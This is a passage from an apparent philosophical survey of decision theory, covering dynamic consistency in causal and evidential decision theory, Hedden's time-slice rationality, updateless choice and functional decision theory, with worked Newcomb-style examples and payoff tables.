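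### Paying to avoid the sale

The sale loses money only on average, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to work out averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier offer that makes the loss certain. The seller makes the prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows all this and can't bind herself to refuse the boxes.

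On Monday, a causal buyer can foresee that she will buy a box on Tuesday, although she may not know which one. She judges that purchase as an onlooker would and expects it to lose her 25 cents, so she pays 20 cents to avoid it. That 20 cents is a certain loss, and she could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

An evidential chooser would also pay on Monday if she knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the fault seems to lie in what CDT recommends on Tuesday. The offer has to come before the sale, because if the seller instead offered to undo the purchase afterwards for a fee, a causal buyer might foresee that she would accept, and so not buy a box. The loss does not depend on the seller knowing more than the buyer, because someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed.

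CDT's defenders already accept that a causal chooser would bind herself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor studies her, but would take both boxes afterwards. They can explain the change by pointing out that she can no longer influence the prediction. An evidential chooser's preference reverses when she looks into a transparent box, because her act is then no longer evidence about what it holds. Neither explanation applies between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made the prediction and the buyer learns nothing new, and the only change is that she goes from predicting whether she will buy to choosing whether to buy.

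Jack Spencer also uses a series of choices to argue against CDT, claiming that the standard theory violates a requirement on preferences called the Guaranteed Principle. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, attributes the violation to an awkward difference in how causal theorists value present and future acts. Rothfus's plan-based version removes that difference and satisfies the principle in Spencer's problem.

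Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar proposal, which they call policy-CDT, under which the buyer would follow on Tuesday the policy she would have bound herself to on Monday. She would turn down Monday's offer, because refusing both offers leaves her 20 cents better off than accepting it, whatever is in the boxes. But by CDT, a policy of refusing Monday's offer and buying the more promising box on Tuesday is better still, by at least 50 cents. So she would save the 20 cents, buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average.

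Policy-CDT also makes her choice depend on where the problem begins. Suppose that on Thursday she decides whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor studies her on Friday, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. On Thursday she would have bound herself to taking one box, so policy-CDT tells her to take one. Without the peppermint decision, her first choice comes after the prediction, so policy-CDT tells her to take both. It is hard to see why a causal theorist would let that earlier decision affect how many boxes she should take. It is also unclear what policy-CDT recommends if Monday's offer goes to the buyer's husband, who shares her bank account, beliefs and decision theory.

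### Newcomb insurance

Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) contains a different two-stage case. Ahmed, who defends EDT, was answering the complaint that a one-boxer always knows she could have done better by taking both boxes. He tried to show that a causal chooser can be in the same position.

In the first stage, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the chooser would take only that box. In the second stage, before anyone opens the box, she must bet on the forecast. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. She is almost certain that the forecast was right. Her total winnings are as follows.

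| Her two choices | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated causal chooser starts with the second stage, where she will bet that the forecast was right, since that bet is favourable whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 75%. In the first stage, if she thinks the forecast was probably one box, she would probably gain $125 by taking one box and $25 by taking both. If she thinks it was probably both, she would probably gain $25 by taking both and lose $75 by taking one. So she makes either the first or the third pair of choices.

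Whatever the forecast, the fourth pair pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. If she used CDT to choose a whole plan, she would reject both plans that she may end up following. An evidential chooser takes one box and bets that the forecast was right, so she too could have had $50 more. Ahmed concludes that the complaint gives no reason to prefer CDT to EDT.

This is weaker evidence against CDT than the sale of boxes, because the causal chooser still finishes $125 or $25 ahead if the forecast was right. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, also denies that the complaint should apply to a series of acts. On this view, a person controls only her present act and should treat her later acts as if they were somebody else's. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma would both do better if they both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone. Similarly,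 the chooser can't take both boxes in the first stage and also make her later self bet that the forecast was wrong.

### When should a plan survive?

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds a coin to the insurance case. The chooser may toss it in the first stage to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land.

Suppose first that she can bind herself to a whole plan. She can settle only on tossing the coin and betting that the forecast was wrong, because every plan without the coin gives her a reason to switch to another. For example, if she planned to take one box and bet that the forecast was right, the opaque box would almost certainly hold $100, and she would do better to take both boxes and bet that the forecast was wrong. The plan with the coin is worth $125 if the opaque box holds money and $25 if it doesn't.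 These are equally likely, so its expected value is $75.

If she can't bind herself, she can take one box, knowing that she will later bet that the forecast was right. Neither choice undermines itself, and she can expect about $125. So she does better without the power to bind herself, unlike Eve or the causal chooser before Newcomb's forecast. According to Schwarz, this is because the predictor gives her better options if she can't choose both acts at once.

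This result assumes a version of CDT that Schwarz calls best-equilibrium CDT. It permits an act only if the act still looks best once the chooser has settled on it. If several acts pass that test, it selects the one with the highest expected utility, also judged once the chooser has settled on it. A permissive version allows any act that passes. Schwarz uses the two versions to assess four principles of dynamic consistency.

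| If a plan … | then … | Does it hold in CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| is one she could rationally choose as a whole | she could rationally make each of its choices in turn | Not in the best-equilibrium version |
| has the highest expected utility by her present beliefs | each of its acts has the highest expected utility once she has performed the earlier ones | No |
| is one she could rationally choose at the start | she could still rationally choose the rest of it after carrying out the earlier parts | In the permissive version, but not the best-equilibrium one |
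| has the highest expected utility, given that she follows it | each of its acts does too, given that she follows the plan and has performed the earlier acts | With further assumptions |

The coin case is a counterexample to the first principle, since the only plan she could choose as a whole isn't the one she should carry out act by act. Schwarz rejects the second principle because some plans look best only while she expects not to follow them. If she expects to take one box, she believes that this was the forecast, so the best plan seems to be taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong. But once she has taken both, she no longer believes that the forecast was one box.

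The third principle is the usual one, and Schwarz's counterexample involves two buttons. The chooser decides whether to press the first and then whether to press the second, and she is certain that a predictor has foreseen both choices. If the predictor forecast that she would press only the first button, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. After any other forecast, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

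At the start, she can settle only on pressing both. If she planned to press just the first, she would expect $12 but would see that pressing neither would pay $15. Once she has pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer possible, so she could settle either on leaving the second button alone, expecting $12, or on pressing it, expecting $10. Under best-equilibrium CDT, she should leave it alone and abandon her plan. Schwarz doubts that this matters much. If a plan was irrational to carry out from the start, there is no obvious reason for her to keep approving of it halfway through.

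Schwarz finds the fourth principle plausible but can prove it only with two further assumptions. The more doubtful one is that the agent always knows what she would do later if she acted differently now. She might not know this if two later options would be equally good.

A reader replied with a case that looks worse for CDT. Someone picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A follows C). A perfectly reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Suppose she picks A, and let x be her probability that she will keep it.

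Keep A: x × $0 + (1 − x) × (−$100) = $100x − $100

Swap for B: x × $100 + (1 − x) × $0 − $60 = $100x − $60

Swapping is $40 better for every value of x, so she follows CDT and pays. The predictor foresaw this and left B empty, so she loses $60 for certain. If she had been someone who would keep her first box, she would have lost nothing.

Schwarz answers that if the chooser can't rationally settle on a box and the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end, she should keep whichever box she ends up with, because she then has no reason to think it is probably empty. But if the predictor can foresee how it will end, Schwarz agrees that she has to swap, and calls the case worrying. The case is at least as serious as Monday's offer, since she pays more for nothing. However, it relies on a perfect predictor, whereas Monday's seller needs to be right only 75% of the time.

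### Could anyone set up the insurance case?

Neal describes a moderately accurate predictor for the ordinary Newcomb's problem who sorts people into categories. He argues that this method wouldn't work for Newcomb insurance, even at 80% accuracy, because some people who follow CDT couldn't make up their minds.

He has in mind people who compare whole plans. If such a person leans towards taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong, she starts to think the predictor foresaw her taking both. She then prefers to take one box and bet that the forecast was wrong. But that preference makes a forecast of one box more likely, so she changes her mind again.

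Neal imagines giving her a display that shows "1" or "2", a button that switches between them, and a deadline she can't predict. She keeps pressing the button until the deadline, when the number showing becomes her choice, so in effect she chooses at random.

Let p be her probability that the forecast was one box. Taking one box and betting that the forecast was wrong is worth $75 whatever p is. Taking both and making the same bet is worth $175p − $25(1 − p), which equals $75 when p is a half. Her deliberation keeps returning her to that point. If her final choice is independent of the forecast and she takes one box with probability q, the forecast is right with probability

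½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

But betting that the forecast was right is favourable only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. To be that accurate, the predictor would have to foresee exactly when she will press the button, which might depend on a stray thought about dinner. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts would be enough.

If she knows about the simulation, she must accept that she may be the simulation. Suppose both versions of her take one box and bet that the forecast was right, so the original gets $125. If only the original switched to taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong, the original would get $175. If only the simulation switched, the original would lose $75. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, her expected payoff from switching is $50, which is less than $125. CDT then agrees with EDT that she should take one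 box and bet that the forecast was right, and she has no reason to change her mind in the second stage.

This argument is convincing about people who compare whole plans, but a sophisticated chooser needn't keep changing her mind. She knows that she will bet on the forecast being right, and leaning towards either number of boxes strengthens her reason to take that number. A predictor might forecast her choice from her category. Neal insists that the forecasts must be reliable for all sensible participants, including those who compare plans, and he doubts that a sophisticated chooser would let her first hunch decide. Still, a version of the case with only sophisticated choosers seems possible without simulation, and Schwarz was defending the choices of these people.

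### Evidence from acts still to come

If a person's acts are evidence about the world, she has to decide whether the acts she plans for later are evidence too. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, take up this question for artificial agents that are part of the environment they act in. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of choices and only one way to extend CDT. The difference is in the probability of the next observation, e, after a history h:

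EDT by acts: P(e | h, a)

EDT by plans: P(e | h, a, and the later acts in the plan)

CDT: P(e | h, do(a))

Here a is the next act, and do(a) means that the chooser supposes she intervenes to make a happen, without treating a as evidence of what led to it.

Their example is a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The chooser can pay a doctor to test her for it and remove it safely. Later she may meet a kitten and have to decide whether to stroke it, which infected people are more likely to do. Under either form of EDT, she wouldn't stroke the kitten, because doing so would be evidence of infection. If she ranks plans, then even before she meets a kitten, she treats the fact that she wouldn't stroke it as evidence that she is healthy, so she doesn't see the doctor. If she ranks acts, she doesn't treat her later choice as evidence that she is healthy, so she sees the doctor.

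The two versions are equivalent for CDT. Supposing that she intervenes on her later acts gives her no evidence about whether she already has the parasite, and those acts can't cause anything she observes before them. Everitt and colleagues prove that the probability of the next observation is therefore the same whether she considers only her next act or all the acts in her plan.

This is consistent with the insurance case, where CDT ranks whole plans differently from the acts the chooser ends up performing. The proof is only about what she should expect to observe next. Everitt and colleagues have her work backwards from the last choice, so she never adopts a plan that she will later reject. They also let her treat her past acts, but not her next one, as evidence.

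Under their version of CDT, the buyer would refuse to pay the 20 cents on Monday, because she would already value Tuesday's purchase as she will on Tuesday, at 50 cents or more. She would then buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's version pays because on Monday she treats her later purchase as evidence that the box will be empty. A causal theorist can therefore avoid the certain loss by valuing present and future acts in the same way, but the buyer then loses more on average.

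Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, find that EDT's dynamic consistency depends on how we understand a plan with instructions such as "if I hear that I will win, I back the Yankees". On one reading, this instruction is true if the agent either doesn't hear that announcement or backs the Yankees. They report that EDT is dynamically inconsistent if plans are made up of instructions read this way. On the other reading, the agent supposes that she has in fact heard the announcement, judges the act on that supposition, and adds up the values of the plan's instructions. They prove that EDT is then dynamically consistent.

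They prefer the second reading because a plan is meant to guide her in situations that actually arise. But that reading doesn't help her with the baseball bets. Backing the Red Sox is a dollar better whichever announcement she supposes she has heard, so the plan to back them every time now ranks highest from the start. She never changes her mind, and over ten games she still expects to lose $7.

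## The view that each moment's choice stands alone, from 2015

All of these losses come from a series of choices, but nobody makes a whole series at once. Someone who has accepted one favourable offer after another could say that she chose well each time, and that there was no further choice for her to get wrong. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends an answer of this kind. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment, and Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) makes two claims about it:

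1. What someone ought to believe or want at a given time does not directly depend on what she believes or wants at other times.
2. When she works out what to believe or want, her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

If this is right, being rational does not require dynamic consistency. A woman whose choice on Tuesday disrupts the plan she made on Monday is no more at fault, for that reason alone, than if it had disrupted her neighbour's plan.

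### Why only the present should count

Hedden's main argument uses a puzzle about personal identity. A machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and creates two exact copies of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we need to know only what evidence the woman in Los Angeles has to say what she should believe. If a rule required her to conditionalise from her own earlier probabilities, we would first have to settle whether the original woman's probabilities were hers.

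He also argues that being reasonable means making sense from one's own perspective, and that a person's perspective consists of her present state of mind. Her past matters only through what it has left there, such as memories.

This view may seem to let people change their minds on a whim. Hedden imagines a physicist who favours a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal, though he learns nothing new all day. The physicist seems irrational, yet delegates at a conference can disagree just as widely without any of them being unreasonable. Hedden explains the difference by their evidence, which varies between the delegates but stays the same for the physicist. He thinks that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of probabilities. If so, someone who always has the probabilities her evidence supports will change them as conditionalising requires, as long as she never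 loses evidence.

That is a strong assumption, and it causes problems when people lose evidence they once had. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that people should sometimes keep beliefs that only their earlier evidence supported, because dropping them would expose people to simple Dutch books and foreseeably make their beliefs less accurate. Hedden's answer to Dutch books that work over time doesn't address the loss of accuracy.

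### What a person can decide now

Hedden had already applied the idea to action in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), a doctoral thesis that includes a chapter called "Options and Diachronic Tragedy". The chapter begins with what counts as an option. A hiker comes to a swollen creek. Wading across would be best, and she could do it, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing, or to give different advice to a second hiker who has the same beliefs and desires but couldn't get across. Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she can make now, such as deciding to try to cross, because these depend only on her state of mind.

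On this view, a series of acts is not an option for an agent, because carrying it out requires the cooperation of her later selves. She may be able to decide now on a whole series, but the value of that decision depends on whether she expects to go through with it. Suppose an editor invites an academic to write an article. The best outcome is to accept and write it, and the worst is to accept and not write it. If the academic expects to put it off forever, she should decline, as a sophisticated chooser would.

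Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had also denied that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational. Hedden bases his denial on his account of options, under which "ought" applies only to what someone can decide at a single time.

### Losses without a mistake

Hedden adapts Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who is fervently left-wing at 20 and knows he will be just as fervently right-wing by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he would rather make the donation available to him then, whatever he does at the other age. But the two donations would cancel out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

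If he knows at 20 that he can settle what he will do at 60, signing the contract without doing so is irrational. If he can't settle it, or wrongly believes that he has, he may give away his whole inheritance for nothing without ever making an irrational decision.

A person can suffer losses like the nobleman's even if her values, unlike his, don't change. Hedden gives a Dutch book against a person who fails to conditionalise, and his figures can be illustrated with a horse race. The bettor thinks rain before the race is as likely as not, and gives her horse a 75% chance of winning if it rains. But if it rains, she will give the horse only a 65% chance. A bookmaker pays her a cent to take the first two of three bets now and, if it rains, another cent to take the third.

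| | No rain | Rain, horse wins | Rain, horse loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Second bet | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Third bet | Not offered | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet has an average gain of zero by the probabilities she has when she takes it, so the extra cent makes each offer favourable. Yet she loses $5, less a cent or two, whatever happens.

Hedden compares the bettor's earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Before the rain, she expects the third bet to cost her $5 on average, since there is an even chance that she will take it and she considers it $10 worse than fair. After the rain, she thinks the first two bets have cost her $5. Each self gains a cent by her own estimate and believes that the other is losing $5. We don't usually call two people irrational, individually or as a pair, when they do this to each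 other, and Hedden thinks we should say the same about two time-slices of one person.

Unlike the prisoners, who care only about themselves, most people care about their future selves. Hedden answers that the bettor's two selves want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. The example of the two friends with the lottery tickets supports his answer, since they too lost money only because they had different information.

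Hedden concludes that Dutch book arguments of this kind beg the question, because they depend on the assumption that a pattern of choices that would be blameless if divided between two people is a fault in one person. That is a good defence, but the comparison can't establish the view by itself, since someone who thinks a person's choices ought to fit together will reject the comparison.

On this view, people who lose money can still be irrational. Hedden suggests that the professor who preferred the first of three jobs to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first may be irrational even if no dean ever exploits her. There can't be more reason to want each job than the next all the way around the circle, so her preferences can't all have good reasons behind them.

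The comparison is less helpful to the causal buyer who paid 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale of boxes, because she has the same information and desires on both days. Hedden could still deny that her choices on the two days must agree, but it is reasonable to be suspicious of the rule she follows. Time-slice rationality is compatible with either CDT or EDT, so it doesn't show that CDT's advice on Tuesday is right.

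### Looking into the boxes

The case for the view is stronger when the chooser has learned something important. In an essay on updateless choice, Anthony DiGiovanni applies the view to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Before she looks, the chooser wants her later self to take one box, but once she has looked, taking both gets her $1,000 more.

If her earlier self could have bound her to taking one box, it should have done so. But DiGiovanni denies that merely intending to take one box binds her later self or gives it a duty to follow through, just as announcing support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to obey it. If the later self takes both boxes and the second one is empty, the fault lies in the earlier self's inability to bind her.

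A supporter of updateless choice might answer that the later self is really choosing a policy, and that taking one box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only in expectation under the prior, which is uncertain about what the boxes hold, whereas the later self can see inside them. The supporter is therefore assuming that the later self should judge the policy by the prior, which is the point in dispute.

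The same charge applies to the time-slice view, which assumes that she should judge by what she knows now. But the two assumptions are not quite equal, because her present beliefs include everything the prior took into account and also the contents of the boxes. Anyone who tells her to set that knowledge aside must therefore give her a reason. The usual reason is that people who would set it aside tend to find more money in the box. She can accept this and still reply that whether she found more money is already settled.

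### Why not just pay?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that this makes life needlessly expensive. If he were Parfit's hitchhiker, stranded in the desert, he would gladly build a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city unless he paid the driver. But DiGiovanni quotes him asking "why not skip all this expensive faff with the bomb" and simply pay. If the bomb costs $5,000, a traveller who builds it and one who can be trusted to pay without it both get home, but the second is $5,000 better off.

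Hedden's account of options offers part of a reply. In the desert, the traveller can decide to build the device and can also decide to pay later. But if she expects to change her mind once she is safe, deciding to pay won't get her home, while the device can. Similarly, two business partners who don't trust each other may pay a lawyer to draw up a contract. They would save the fee if both could be relied on, but that doesn't show that either has a selfish reason to keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

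This explains why she might build the device, but not why she should refuse to pay once she is home. DiGiovanni uses a comparison to explain the refusal. The traveller's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the daughter does, meets her and the driver in the city. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that the mother burn $5. It seems obvious that the mother has no reason to do it. If the traveller's later self is related to her earlier self as the mother is to her daughter, the later self has no reason to pay either.

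That reply rests on intuition alone, and the intuition weakens if we make the cases more alike. In the original story, the driver's reason for rescuing the daughter had nothing to do with what the mother would do. Suppose instead that he had known the mother for years and stopped only because he could tell she would burn the money. Some people will now think she should burn it, and others will still see no point. Carlsmith's question relies on an opposing intuition, that a useful commitment is worth keeping for its own sake, so neither side can use this case to refute the other.

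### Intentions that last

Bratman's work on planning suggests a more practical objection. There is always some gap between forming an intention and acting on it, so people could hardly get anything done if their earlier intentions carried no weight. DiGiovanni answers that usually nothing relevant changes in the gap, so the reasons for forming the intention still hold. In other cases the intention itself settles what the person does, leaving her nothing to decide. But someone who has just looked into the boxes has learned something relevant and still has a choice to make.

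People also get their later selves to do things they would rather not do. But someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to stay than to go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret may feel guilty about telling it. A time-slice can take these present motives into account. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine feeling worse for taking both boxes with the money in plain view. That is one person's reaction, and someone who prides herself on keeping resolutions might react differently.

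The harder case is a person who has no such motives. A review of Hedden's 2015 book *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a student who keeps changing her mind about what to study and so never finishes her degree. Hedden wants to call her irrational. The reviewer points out that she may have a definite preference each day, and that each day's subject would lead to a degree if she stuck to it. In that case, she doesn't seem to be at fault at any one moment. The reviewer suggests that Hedden should accept this and say that her failing is indecisiveness rather than irrationality.

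Hedden holds a similar view of intentions. According to Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* (2017), Hedden compares having stable intentions to having a good memory, which is useful but not something reason requires. Lenman objects that if all that matters is getting each decision right, someone who decided everything at random and, by miraculous luck, always chose correctly would count as perfectly rational. He adds that people want their lives to go well as a whole, so a theory that assesses each moment separately seems a poor fit for practical reasoning. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) also criticises the view, arguing that reason requires people at least to fill in the details of their partial plans over time. For example, someone who means to visit a friend next month must at some point work out how to get there.

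A defender of this view can say that on any day, a person who wants to make the visit has reason to take whatever steps are then needed. This accounts for much of ordinary planning but not for the student's case. The comparison with memory is almost the only support for the claim that she is merely indecisive.

Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why such people strike us as irrational even if they aren't. In one example, a game-show contestant slightly prefers a beach holiday to a skiing holiday, so she puts a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday. Moments later she prefers skiing and takes the other box, without the voucher, which makes her seem foolish. In a second version, she doesn't know which box holds the holiday she prefers, so she puts the voucher in the one with a five-in-six chance of holding it. She turns out to be wrong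 and takes the other box, but this time she seems unlucky rather than foolish.

In both versions she could have had the same holiday and $50 more. Doody explains the difference between them by proposing that people have a standing desire to tell flattering, believable stories about themselves. In the first version, the contestant could have hidden her change of heart by taking the box with the voucher. By exposing it, she frustrates something she wants at that moment, so even a time-slice theorist can criticise her. This explanation needs no rule that applies over time. But it doesn't apply to the imaginary choosers of decision theory, who care only about money, and Doody has to say that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about them.

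### Wanting to be someone else

The remaining objection is that a person who foresees these losses would want to change how she chooses. DiGiovanni agrees that before the predictor studies her, it may be reasonable for her to convince herself that updateless choice is rational. Time-slice rationality is a standard for judging decisions, and a person can meet it without believing in it.

It doesn't follow that her later acts will be rational. Hedden notes that people who overrate their own talents tend to be happier and more creative, but this doesn't make it irrational to judge one's talents accurately. This reply doesn't depend on intuitions about boxes or drivers. It shows that one can't infer that a way of choosing is irrational merely because someone would be glad to lose it, though it may be irrational for some other reason.

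DiGiovanni also warns against using the argument in cases where it no longer applies. Some people use it to defend views about how to reason from the fact that one exists, although no earlier self existed to want a commitment. Others may sacrifice real gains for intentions that never bound them and so never brought the benefits of a commitment.

Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* argues for the updateless view on grounds beyond the usefulness of being a certain kind of chooser. Demski thinks an agent is essentially a collection of parts and decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's heart and teeth both serve its survival. Good advice should serve that purpose without setting the parts against one another. The chooser wants money both before and after she looks into the boxes, so a theory is bad advice for the agent as a whole if it has her later self undo what her earlier self hoped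 for.

The later self can reply that she shares the purpose and would be delighted for both of them to have the million, but that leaving $1,000 behind can't bring this about. Whether that reply is enough depends on whether advice is for the person choosing now or for the agent as a whole, and Hedden's puzzle about the copied woman makes it risky to assume that it is always clear who the whole agent is. Demski also concedes that it is hard to say what the prior should contain, and that this is a real drawback of updateless choice. Someone who chooses by her present beliefs avoids this difficulty.

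## Choosing the output of a decision procedure, from 2017

The chooser with transparent boxes and her earlier self disagree, but both assume that she is choosing an act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that she instead think of herself as choosing the output of her decision procedure. The predictor forecasts her choice by modelling that procedure, so its output determines both the forecast and the act.

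Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma between a person and her perfect psychological twin. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. They sit in separate rooms and reason in exactly the same way. Under CDT she should defect, because she gains $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she asks how their shared reasoning should end. If it ends in cooperation, both cooperate, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

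Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7,336 on one can be nearly certain that the other shows it too. Both results depend on the same sum, a relation they call subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, which FDT ignores.

In CDT, the chooser supposes that she intervenes on her act. In FDT, she supposes that she intervenes on the output of her procedure:

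CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), x]

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the utility she will get, and x is what she has observed. P contains her probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what, including which events depend on her procedure. FDT(P, G, x) stands for whatever the procedure returns for those inputs, which she needn't know in advance.

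In Newcomb's problem, both her act and the forecast depend on the output of her decision procedure, so if she supposes that the output is "one box", she also supposes that the predictor very probably foresaw it. Taking one box is therefore worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so she takes one. A follower of EDT gets the same figures, but she counts everything that her act is evidence of, whereas a follower of FDT counts only what depends on her procedure.

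A case about termites separates the two theories. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in just two situations. Either the house has no termites and she will pay when she gets the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this. Under EDT she should pay, because once she has the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. If the house has them with probability t, the two plans are worth

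Pay: −$1,000,000t − $1,000(1 − t)

Refuse: −$1,000,000t

Under both CDT and FDT she refuses.

### How it relates to updateless choice

In the causal formula, the chooser takes the observation x as known when she works out what to expect. In the FDT formula, x is only an input to the procedure, and it identifies which of the procedure's outputs she is now choosing. Dai's updateless theory uses observations in the same way as FDT.

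Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to transparent boxes. Their predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the chooser would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. Suppose she would take both boxes if the second were empty. Leaving the $1,000 when she sees the million is worth $990,010, and taking it is worth $11,000, so she should leave it. But if the second box is empty, she should take the $1,000, because this predictor, unlike Meacham's stingy one, doesn't consider what she would do in that case.

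MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that FDT makes two separate changes to CDT. They draw graphs in which a person's decision rule, which states what she would do after each observation, has a node of its own. One change is that she intervenes on this rule and doesn't condition on what she has seen:

E[U | do(rule = d)]

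The other change is in what it means to intervene. Suppose two computers run the same program. A physical intervention on one copy leaves the other as it was, while a logical intervention, on what the program returns, affects both. Someone could accept either change without the other, which gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
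|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless causal chooser takes one box because, in these graphs, her rule already exists when the predictor makes the forecast and influences it. She defects against her twin because the twin's rule is a separate physical thing. (The 2017 formula selects only the output for the present observation, while MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as selecting a whole rule. Dai's original theory and UDT1.1 differ in the same way.)

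The table is relevant to the criticisms of FDT because an objection to one change may not count against the other. A person could accept that her choice and her twin's depend on the same procedure and still insist on taking the $1,000 she can see.

### Supposing that the procedure returned something else

A fixed procedure with fixed inputs can return only one result. If it returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to 3,159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow from an impossible supposition, and they regard this as FDT's main disadvantage compared with CDT. Their formula assumes that the chooser has the right graph. Researchers can discover ordinary causes through observation and experiment, but they have no method for discovering what depends on a procedure's output.

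Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. But as Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*, when mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the chooser reasoned this way, she would conclude that if her procedure returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also hold a million dollars. An open conjecture is easier to reason about because nobody has yet found a contradiction in it, but that is little help to a chooser who already knows what her procedure returns.

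Schwarz asks why the agent can't just suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, since such people are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which she imagines using a different decision procedure. They object that the predictor modelled her actual procedure, so she would still need to know what the forecast would have been if that procedure had behaved differently. This seems to overstate the difficulty in Newcomb's problem, because if she had been a different kind of person, a good predictor would have studied that person and made a different forecast. The objection is stronger in the twin case, because if she had been different, she might no longer have resembled her twin.

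MacDermott and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the problem. Updateless EDT needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, which a person could estimate by watching how similar people fare. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers suspect are badly defined. If they are right, she can reach nearly all of FDT's verdicts without supposing anything impossible.

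In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things carry out the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours would show none, and no sign wherever ours would show a minus. The two calculators compute different functions if the minus sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if people there use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks that only our interpretation settles which function the foreign calculator computes, and that the same goes for whether the predictor ran the chooser's procedure. In replies to the essay, Abram Demski answers that we need such facts anyway, for example to say whether something is suffering. This argument will persuade only people who think suffering is a matter of computation.

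Many predictors wouldn't model anyone's decision procedure. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. Under FDT the forecast looks like a mere correlation, so the chooser should take both boxes. MacAskill considers this a serious failure, because the appeal of taking one box doesn't depend on how the predictor works. Demski is willing to accept taking both boxes in some such cases, and Neal recommends it when the predictor sorts people into categories.

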